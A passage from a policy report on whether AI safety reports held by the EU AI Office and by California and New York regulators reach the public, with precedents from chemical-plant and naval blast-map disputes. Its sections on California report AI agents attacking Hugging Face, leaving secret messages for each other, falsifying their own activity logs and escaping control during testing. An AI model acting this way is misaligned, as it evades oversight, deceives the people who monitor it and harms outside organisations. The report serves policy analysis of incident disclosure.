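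Article 4(2) requires the Commission to disclose a document despite the harm if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In practice the applicant has to show that interest, whereas under the UK Act the department has to show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. General appeals to transparency seldom succeed. The Commission must also release any part of a document that no exception covers, unless one of the presumptions described below applies.

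### What the AI Office can obtain

Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask companies that provide general-purpose AI models for documents, evaluate the models, and request measures, which can include withdrawing a model from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these three powers as steps of increasing severity.

The second power, under Article 92, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office may do this if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the Act, or to investigate "systemic risks", broadly those serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or for its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation.

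The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A package of amendments came into force on July 27, a few days before enforcement began, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendments did not change the power to evaluate models; the European Commission's *Article 92*, which marks amended passages, shows none. They did strengthen the AI Office's powers over certain AI products, such as those that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office must now publish its decisions on breaches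 involving these products, including the company's name and any penalty. The articles on enforcement against model providers contain no similar duty.

#### Frameworks and model reports

The AI Office can also learn a great deal without using these powers. Developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to giving the AI Office two main kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the company's final approval.

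The second is a model report, which is due by the time a model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days. The Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a report to include:

- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks, with the methods and scoring
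- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality terms allow
- the safeguards and their limitations
- a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

A company can redact a model report only where national security law requires it to. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and usually gets an update at least every six months on a company's most capable models. One report could therefore contain scores, transcripts, weaknesses and the thresholds the company judged them against. Such a report would be among the most useful documents for an outsider checking a developer's safety claims, but it might be just as useful to a competitor or an attacker.

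Under the Code, companies promise the AI Office "access" to a report, through a public link or a secure channel that the office specifies. If officials only read the report on a company's own server, the Commission might argue that it never possessed a copy and has nothing to disclose.

### How the courts reconcile secrecy and access

Samwald and colleagues state that the AI Office will handle the information it receives in accordance with Article 78 of the AI Act. The rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of information it obtains, to protect trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security, among other things. The Commission must also delete data that it no longer needs for the purpose for which it collected them, so a requester who waits several years may find that the logs are gone.

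Article 78 leaves the right of access in place, because it requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001. When two EU regulations are in tension and neither expressly has priority, the courts try to apply both. An institution must therefore normally read each requested document and decide whether an exception covers it. For some kinds of file, however, the courts let the institution presume that disclosure would do harm, without examining the individual documents.

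The leading case is *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010). The Commission was investigating public aid to a German glassmaker, and the company asked for the documents in the file. The Commission refused without assessing them one by one. A lower court annulled the refusal for that reason, but the Court of Justice reversed its decision. It reasoned as follows:

1. The rules on state aid gave the member state certain rights to see the Commission's file, but gave none to the company that received the aid.
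2. If the company could get the same documents by applying as a member of the public, the limits in those rules would mean little.
3. The Commission could therefore presume that disclosing the file would undermine the purpose of its investigation.
4. An applicant could still defeat the presumption by showing that it did not fit a particular document, or that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

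The glassmaker showed neither and lost. Few applicants succeed, because they have to argue about documents they have not read. The courts have also held that an institution relying on a presumption need not release even the harmless parts of a document, so the presumption removes the EU's version of segregability.

The courts have since accepted similar presumptions for merger reviews, pending infringement proceedings against member states and anti-fraud investigations. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* notes that in all these cases, the procedural rules deny third parties access to the file and bind the Commission to secrecy.

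The AI Act partly fits that pattern. It has the secrecy rule in Article 78, and the 2026 amendments let companies under investigation over AI products, but not the public, see parts of the AI Office's file. The Act's own rules on investigating models have no such clause on file access, although they require the Commission to adopt detailed procedural safeguards, which could include one. Courts seem likely to uphold a presumption against disclosure for an ongoing investigation into a model. The presumption would be harder to defend for a model report that a developer submitted routinely.

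#### The dispute over X's risk report

A dispute under another EU law shows how the Commission might respond to requests for AI Office documents. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and report to the Commission. In September 2023 a journalist asked for the first report by X, formerly Twitter. The Commission refused in November, saying that it had to protect X's commercial interests. It opened an investigation into X in December, and the following June it gave a second reason for refusing, which was that all documents in an investigation file were presumed confidential.

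X published a redacted version in November 2024, as the DSA required, but the journalist thought the redactions excessive. The Commission still declined to examine the report. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), the Commission argued that disclosure would damage its dialogue with platforms, and that officials would have to judge highly sensitive information on their own if X did not answer a consultation. It also described the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance as a private interest.

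The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, rejected all of this in May 2026 and found maladministration. She wrote that judging commercial sensitivity is part of the Commission's job under the regulation, and that the public has a growing interest in timely information about platforms' risks, partly because new AI tools are developing so quickly. She was persuasive on these points. If an unanswered letter justified a refusal, any company could keep its documents secret by not replying. But the Commission had already rejected her recommendation, and more than two and a half years after the request, it had given the journalist nothing beyond what X had chosen to publish.

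Her reasoning would give weaker support to a request for an AI model report. She relied heavily on the DSA's requirement that platforms publish their reports, which meant X could not expect the whole document to stay secret. The AI Act does not require developers to publish model reports, and the Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only in some circumstances.

A requester could find a better precedent in a case about medicines. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the agency from releasing a clinical study report that the company had submitted to get a drug approved. The Court of Justice held that the agency did not have to presume the report confidential, and that the company had to explain specifically how releasing each passage could harm it. Like a clinical study report, a model report is evidence that a company gives a regulator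 about a product's safety. The comparison is imperfect because the agency wanted to release the study, so the court did not have to decide whether the agency could have refused.

The law on presumptions of confidentiality may change. In 2024 the Commission adopted rules that list kinds of file it presumes confidential. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* criticises these rules, which include DSA investigations without citing a court ruling that supports this. Two challenges to the rules were pending before the General Court in November 2025. A ruling against the Commission would make it harder to presume that AI files are confidential too.

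### Requests about AI so far

No known request, Ombudsman inquiry or court case from 2025 or 2026 concerns an AI Office model evaluation or a developer's model report. The AI Office gained the power to evaluate models only in August, so there may be few evaluation records to request.

In December 2025 a researcher asked the AI Office who had taken part in drafting the Code, what the Commission's consultants had done and what participants had said about systemic risk. The Commission extended its deadline to January 29, missed it, and on February 10 proposed that he limit his request to 15 documents. It also told him what it held, including 354 feedback forms on the first draft alone. He replied that the limit had no basis in the regulation and asked for many more documents. The Commission then sent three further replies with 17 attachments in total.

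The regulation lets an institution seek a "fair solution" with someone who requests a very large number of documents, but it sets no figure. Fifteen documents seems very low for research on a consultation of this size. Still, the argument was mostly about workload, and the Commission did not treat the drafting papers as secret.

Two complaints to the Ombudsman also concerned the Code, though not access to documents. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups complained of conflicts of interest among consultants who supported the drafting. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into whether the Code wrongly excuses some developers from recording energy use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026).

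An earlier request suggests that persistence can help. In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked for the trade department's papers on the proposed AI Act, and by August it had received no reply. The organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who later closed the case as settled after the Commission granted wider access. The papers concerned lawmaking and contained far fewer company secrets than a report on an AI model would.

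### What a requester would probably get today

| Document | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Papers on the drafting of the Code | Many of them, after delays |
| A developer's safety framework | Whatever the developer has published, and perhaps a little more |
| A model report, with no investigation open | Refusal at first, perhaps partial release after a challenge |
| A model report in an open investigation | Refusal of the whole document |
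| The AI Office's own evaluation | Refusal while the case is open, perhaps partial release later |

A requester would do best to ask for a model report before any investigation begins and name the parts that matter most, such as the evaluation scores and the reasons for accepting the risks. If the developer has already published similar scores, the Commission would struggle to explain how releasing the requested ones would hurt the company. Random samples of dangerous outputs would be much harder to obtain, and for some of them the public security exception would be enough to refuse access.

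Once the AI Office closes a case, protecting the investigation becomes a weaker reason to withhold documents, though commercial and security objections can remain. The AI Office's conclusions might then be easier to obtain than the developer's report, because officials wrote them and can separate them from the company's technical details.

### Should the public see summaries of model reports?

The Code gives the public some information without an access request. Signatories are to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, with a high-level account of the risks they found and the safeguards they adopted. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as a requirement that makes public scrutiny possible.

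The Code calls for a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and exempts models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already judged safe. Companies may also remove from it sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. A developer that preferred to publish nothing could argue that the AI Office has the full report and that a public summary would not reduce any risk.

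That position has some merit. Developers may write more frankly for a regulator than for journalists and competitors, and the section on a safeguard's limitations is valuable only if it is candid. Unlike readers of a summary, the AI Office can also demand more evidence. But it has limited staff, and outside researchers have often found faults that developers and governments missed. Those researchers cannot question a company's reasons for accepting a risk without seeing those reasons.

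The Commission's warning in the X case about lost trust would be somewhat more persuasive here. Anjinho answered it by saying that platforms must cooperate by law. AI developers must also hand over documents when the Commission demands them, but the Code is voluntary, so a company that disliked publicity could leave it and wait for formal requests. Companies still have a good reason to stay, because one that left would have to prove in some other way that it complied with the Act.

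A company that writes its own summary chooses what to leave out. The AI Office has the unredacted report, so it could compare the two and say publicly whether the summary is fair. Article 78 would not obviously prevent this, because the Office could say that a summary omits an important test result without revealing the result.

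## California and New York: safety reports kept out of public-records laws

Developers do most of the testing of their own models, and freedom-of-information laws do not cover results that stay inside a company. California and New York have tried to change this by requiring the largest developers to publish some safety findings and send others to a state office. Both legislatures also exempted the reports sent to the state from public-records laws.

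### What developers must publish in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of "catastrophic risk" and their results. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in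 property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or similar crime without supervision, or escaping control.

The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. As with METR's report on Anthropic, a reader who thinks a redaction is excessive cannot challenge it in court. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

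### What goes to the state, and what stays secret

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give OES in writing. All developers covered by SB 53 must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

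| Document | Who gets it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | The text, with the company's redactions |
| Transparency report on a released model | Everyone | Summaries, with the company's redactions |
| Assessment of risk from internal use | OES, in summary | Nothing |
| Incident report | OES | Anonymised totals |
| Employee's report of a danger or violation | The attorney general, among others | Anonymised totals |

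SB 53 exempts the last three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. The exemption applies whether or not releasing a document would do harm, much like the 1959 law that protects the National Security Agency's activities. The exemption also has no expiry date, so OES could refuse to release a ten-year-old report about a fault the developer repaired within a week.

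OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets or security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the copies legislators receive may be redacted. The statute does not similarly permit sharing internal-use assessments, which OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to see them.

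From January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both annual reports go to the Legislature and the governor, and the exemption does not cover them, so the public should be able to read them. The law does not require a similar report on internal-use assessments.

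### The legislature's reasons

California's constitution requires the legislature to explain any new limit on public access to government records. In SB 53, the legislature's only stated reason was that releasing the exempt reports might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. It did not cite trade secrets, which the bill protects elsewhere, or explain why OES could not redact the dangerous passages and release the rest.

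An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose their internal-use assessments to the public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's supporters dropped this requirement, along with independent audits starting in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

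A version of California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have exempted developers' safety protocols and audit reports from the Public Records Act. But according to the committee's description of the bill, the public would have received redacted copies. The exemption would therefore have covered only the redacted material, whereas under SB 53 the public does not get even a redacted incident report.

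The exemption may be narrower than it appears. California's constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, although SB 53 calls for its own provisions to be read "liberally" to achieve its purposes. The exemption covers reports, so it should not cover OES's instructions to its staff or the letters in which developers chose their reporting schedules. A requester could ask for those letters to find out which companies had contacted OES.

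### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators negotiated a few stronger terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

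The final act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from New York's Freedom of Information Law, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out. Developers can redact what they publish on much the same grounds as in California. The main differences for someone seeking information are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
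| Safety framework | Describes how the company "approaches" each risk | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each risk |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Risks to secrets and security when the state shares a report | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials may consider them |
| Annual reports | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules. Its annual report may also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could publish much more than the totals California will release, but it doesn't have to. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act has no whistleblower protections and requires no outside audits. The public will therefore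 depend heavily on what developers and the new office choose to disclose.

### The first year in California

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an OES official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models had entered other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those either.

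Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law may not have applied. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring
- this happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour
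- the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguable and the third was the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, before METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified some of their own activity logs. Those findings make it much easier to argue that there was deception, but not that the third condition was met. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws probably have the same gap.

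A report would have contained little anyway, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The outside investigation that OpenAI permitted produced far more information, although OpenAI limited it to 18 days of activity and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

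Nobody outside the government seems to know whether OES has received any incident reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Unsurprisingly, no one appears to have gone to court over the exemption, since a requester would have little to argue once OES showed that a document fell into an exempt category.

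California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has obtained more information by other means. He opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 he sued the company under the state's law on unfair and unlawful business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told his office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

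OpenAI can contest these allegations. But the public learned the figure of 80 from a lawsuit and might never have learned it from the reporting system. If none of those incidents met SB 53's definition, OES's first annual report will not count them.

California may soon widen the definition. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends more incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to build on SB 53, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill in *RTFB*. Wider reporting would give the state more information, but the public would mostly see larger totals unless legislators also change the exemption.

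### Is a fixed exemption better than a judge's decision?

Suppose a developer tells OES that an unreleased model has disabled part of its monitoring. Without SB 53's exemption, OES could still withhold the report under the Public Records Act's general balancing test, but it would have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the public interest in disclosure. A judge could read the report and order OES to release a redacted copy. Under SB 53, the judge only has to decide whether the document is an incident report.

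The exemption benefits developers because they know before writing a report that public-records law won't require its release. If a developer expected a court to release the text, its lawyers might remove everything that SB 53 does not require. The exemption also means OES doesn't have to judge which sentences would help an attacker. An emergency agency may lack the expertise to do this, and it could not undo a mistaken release. Arnold and Llerena, who want much more reporting, agree that companies need clear rules on confidentiality.

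However, the law requires developers to report, whereas the nuclear utilities in *Critical Mass* volunteered their safety reports. The exemption can therefore affect how frank a report is, but not whether a developer has to file one. A report with only the minimum contents would also seldom help an attacker. Secrecy is much easier to justify for a detailed report on an unrepaired weakness, but OES could probably have withheld that under the balancing test even without the exemption.

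The better part of SB 53 is its requirement that developers publish information without waiting for a request. Nobody has to know which document to ask for, wait months for a reply or hire a lawyer. A company can also be fined for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition might push developers to disclose less. There is no equivalent federal law, and the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to publish less.

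The weakness is that SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of a model's risk assessments only when it releases the model. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face attack. The committee noted that the working group Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 drew a parallel with the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer. Yet the final bill keeps developers' assessments of their unreleased models secret, and those are probably the closest equivalent to the tobacco companies' private research.

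### What supporters and critics said

Supporters defend SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a bargain in which the state lets companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is persuasive, and the public-records exemption makes the problem worse because journalists cannot compare what a company told the state with what it told the public.

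Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, thought the bill required too much disclosure. They warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the internal-use assessments from OES, and they objected to having to justify redactions. In support, they quoted the same working group's advice that specific vulnerabilities need careful handling. But the group also wrote in that passage that general details about risks can be made public without undermining security, which supports redacting reports rather than withholding them entirely.

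The committee's lists of supporters and opponents include no press association or open-records group. Such groups usually object to blanket exemptions, arguing that officials should have to justify each refusal because a category chosen in advance will also cover harmless or embarrassing documents. Arnold and Llerena make the related point that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from people outside government, who could contribute only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made the basic facts public.

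### Federal pre-emption

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have not overridden either act so far. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

California could also choose to rely on federal incident reporting. OES may accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own, even if that standard does not require developers to send California anything. The reports might then go only to the federal government, where California's exemption would not apply.

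Similarly, whenever OES shares an incident report with a federal agency, a Californian might have a better chance of getting it from that agency than from OES. The agency's copy would probably be an agency record under FOIA, and a California statute is unlikely to qualify under Exemption 3. The agency could still rely on Exemption 4 or another ground, but it would have to justify withholding the report and to release any part it could reasonably separate.

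## Earlier disputes over hazard data: chemical plants and naval explosives

California and New York exempted their most sensitive AI reports from public-records laws altogether. Congress faced a similar problem with chemical plants in 1999 and compromised by letting people read the dangerous information but making it hard to copy. A few years later, a man who lived near a naval base asked how far an explosion there might reach, and his case went to the Supreme Court. In both disputes, the same document could help neighbours protect themselves and help an attacker choose a target.

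### Worst-case accidents on the internet

In 1984 a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people. The next year a leak at a plant in West Virginia sent 134 people to the hospital. Congress passed a law on emergency planning in 1986 and amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. The 1990 amendments required plants with large quantities of very dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans and gave the public the right to see them.

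In each plan, the plant's owner has to analyse one or more hypothetical accidents, including a worst case. The owner estimates how far the chemical or blast would travel, how many people live within that distance, and what kinds of buildings and parks it would reach, but not how likely the accident is.

More than 15,000 plants came under the program, and the first plans were due in June 1999. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose to rely partly on publicity instead of ordering specific new safety measures, according to its *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000). It expected neighbours who read the plans to press owners to reduce the danger.

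EPA intended to put the plans online in a searchable database. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could search it anonymously for a plant to attack. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (EPA and Department of Justice, 2000) explains that EPA therefore posted the plans without the accident scenarios. But anyone could still use FOIA to request the scenarios in electronic form and post them.

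In August 1999, Congress passed Public Law 106-40, the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which exempted the scenarios from FOIA for at least a year. The government had that year to assess how much posting them online would increase the risk of an attack and how much disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents, and to issue a rule on access that minimised the risk of both attacks and accidents. It published the rule on August 4, 2000, one day before the deadline.

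### What the two assessments found

EPA assessed the benefits of publicity. Between mid-1994 and mid-1999, the plants had reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people and injured 8,300. EPA's main evidence that publicity could reduce such accidents came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factory emissions created by the 1986 law. Reported emissions had fallen 43% since 1988, while industrial production had risen 28%. Factories that the press had named among the worst polluters appeared to have cut their emissions more than others.

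This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. EPA acknowledged that other factors, such as regulation, contributed to the fall. A factory that reaches a list of the worst polluters after an unusually bad year will also probably improve the next year, regardless of press coverage. However, EPA found the same pattern among factories with fairly low emissions that had received bad press, which is harder to explain this way.

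EPA also found that people used hazard information far more when it was convenient to get. About 560,000 facilities had to report their hazardous chemicals to local emergency committees, yet people asked those committees for the information only about 3,500 times a year. Scorecard, a campaign group's website that ranked polluters and explained the health effects of their emissions, had more than half a million page views a month.

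The Justice Department concluded that posting the scenarios would make an attack more likely, because they included estimates of distance and population that someone planning to kill many people would want to know. Nobody had yet deliberately caused such a release in the United States, but the authorities had stopped two recent plots. Critics pointed out that anyone could calculate similar figures from public sources. The department replied that this took skill and effort, and that nobody had put a comprehensive collection online.

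Neither assessment estimated how many lives would be saved or lost, because the agencies thought the data were too poor. They chose caution because a deliberate release would probably do more harm than an accident, and because the danger from posting would begin at once, while plants would take time to become safer.

Their argument about harm leaves out how often accidents and attacks occurred. Serious accidents were happening about once a day, and no attack had succeeded. But one successful attack near a large city could have killed more people than decades of accidents, so the agencies' caution was reasonable even though they could not show that it would save lives overall.

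### Fifty-five reading rooms

The rule, now 40 CFR part 1400, divided the information among several routes:

| Route | What a person could see | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reading room | Full scenarios for plants anywhere in the country | Ten plants a month, photo identification, handwritten notes only |
| Local emergency agency | Full scenarios for local plants | Handwritten notes only, and the agency could decline to take part |
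| EPA's website | Less sensitive details, such as safety systems | None |
| Address check | Whether a release from at least one plant might reach an address | No plant names |
| The plant itself | Whatever the owner chose to release | Set by the owner |

Some people wanted the agencies to ban note-taking, since a visitor could post the notes online. The agencies refused, reasoning that handwritten notes would lack the authority of a government document and that building a large database from them would take a very long time.

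Few people used the rooms. EPA's 2013 *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* projected about 300 visitors a year to the 55 federal rooms, based on the previous three years. Most visits were to the room at EPA's Washington headquarters, the only one open without an appointment, so the other 54 averaged fewer than three visitors a year each. The agencies had once expected about 1,500 local committees to request the data, but only about 13 a year did.

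In 2013, EPA estimated that 865 people and agencies would use the whole system each year. Its 2025 estimate was 377 (EPA, *Proposed Information Collection Request; Comment Request; Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, 2025).

The low numbers may partly reflect a lack of interest. The 1999 law also made plants hold public meetings or post notices about their scenarios, and early reports suggested that very few people came to the meetings, even when personally invited. But EPA had warned in its assessment that people rarely ask for paper records.

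The limits also shut out the people most likely to use the data well. At ten plants a month, a journalist would need 125 years to compare all 15,000. The compromise denied everyone a searchable list that ranked plants by the number of people at risk. An attacker would want such a list, but a similar ranking had made the emissions data popular.

The 1999 law punished officials only for wilful disclosure, but EPA found that many local officials were unwilling to obtain or discuss the scenarios in case they revealed something by accident. Congress probably did not intend this effect. Officials who receive confidential AI test results could easily become just as cautious, even about findings they are free to share.

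Some critics thought the rule allowed too much access. Logomasini (2010) complained in *Freedom of Information or Right to Terrorize* that it made the information "readily available to nearly anyone". That is hard to reconcile with the small number of visitors, though an attacker would need only one visit.

The dispute over other information in the plans has continued. According to the Office of Management and Budget, EPA issued new accident rules in 2017, repealed major parts of them in 2019 and issued stronger ones in 2024. Jones Day's *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History* (2025) says the 2024 rule offered more information to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. EPA also put a map of the plants online in 2024. The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) reports that EPA took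 the map down in April 2025 after industry lobbyists demanded its removal.

The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025) asked for the map to be restored, arguing that its data were not security-sensitive. The map presumably left out the worst-case scenarios, which the 2000 rule still restricted. In February 2026 EPA proposed weakening the 2024 rule. The proposal would end the public's right to request detailed plans and was still pending in November, according to The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026).

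The reading rooms have lasted for a quarter of a century because Congress required public access to paper copies. EPA had posted the map by choice and could remove it just as easily, much as officials could tell CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The reading rooms show that a statute can preserve partial access to dangerous information through several changes of government, but also that such access may achieve little if it is inconvenient.

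### The blast maps of Indian Island

The Navy stores weapons and explosives on Indian Island in Puget Sound, near Seattle. It calculates how far apart to keep them so that one explosion does not set off the rest, and some of its maps show what a hypothetical explosion would do. Glen Milner, a local activist, asked for this information under FOIA in 2003 and 2004. About 1,000 files matched his request, and the Navy withheld 81 of them, according to Courthouse News.

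The Navy relied mainly on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". The argument had precedent in *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1981), in which the D.C. Circuit let an agency use the exemption to withhold a surveillance manual. Several courts then applied it to any mainly internal record whose release might help people break the law. Lawyers called this reading "High 2", and used "Low 2" for routine matters such as parking and sick leave.

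High 2 gave agencies something close to a general exemption for dangerous information. Agencies cited Exemption 2 more than 72,000 times in 2009. The Forest Service had wrongly used it to withhold the locations of bird nests.

In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected High 2 by a vote of eight to one. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "personnel" in Exemption 2 refers to human resources, and that nobody would describe a chart of explosions that way. She accepted that releasing the maps could make the weapons less secure, but the Navy still lost on Exemption 2 because, she wrote, "Congress has not enacted the FOIA exemption the Government desires".

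Kagan wrote that the Navy could instead protect such information by classifying it, or by relying on a separate secrecy statute or on Exemption 7's clause about people's safety. If none of these worked, the government could ask Congress for a new law.

The old reading would have suited AI testing well. Under High 2, courts had let agencies withhold assessments of weaknesses in the Commerce Department's computer security plans, and the figures that alert the Education Department to possible misuse of its funds. A report on a model's weaknesses closely resembles the first, and a risk threshold the second. NIST could probably have used the same argument to protect its private test questions. Since 2011 it has needed another ground, which may be one reason current disputes depend so much on classification, drafts and company secrets.

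Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented alone, warned that the alternatives would not always work. Classifying a document takes time and makes it harder to share with the local fire and police departments that may need it. Likewise, if CAISI classified a finding to keep it from requesters, hospitals and software companies whose staff have no security clearance could not see it either.

Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the majority, thought Exemption 7 might fill much of the gap. It covers records compiled "for law enforcement purposes", which he argued include preventing crime and maintaining security. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. U.S. Section, International Boundary and Water Commission* (2014) and let the agency withhold maps of the areas that would flood if dams on the Rio Grande failed.

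Exemption 7 may therefore help the government more in an AI case than its wording suggests. CAISI is a testing center, not a police agency, so it would have to show that it compiled an evaluation to prevent crimes or attacks. It might succeed with a test of hacking skills that it ran for a security agency, but it would probably fail with a comparison of prices.

Milner's victory helped later requesters more than it helped him. He spent more than eight years seeking the records, and the Navy never released all of them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

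### A secrecy law that requires weighing

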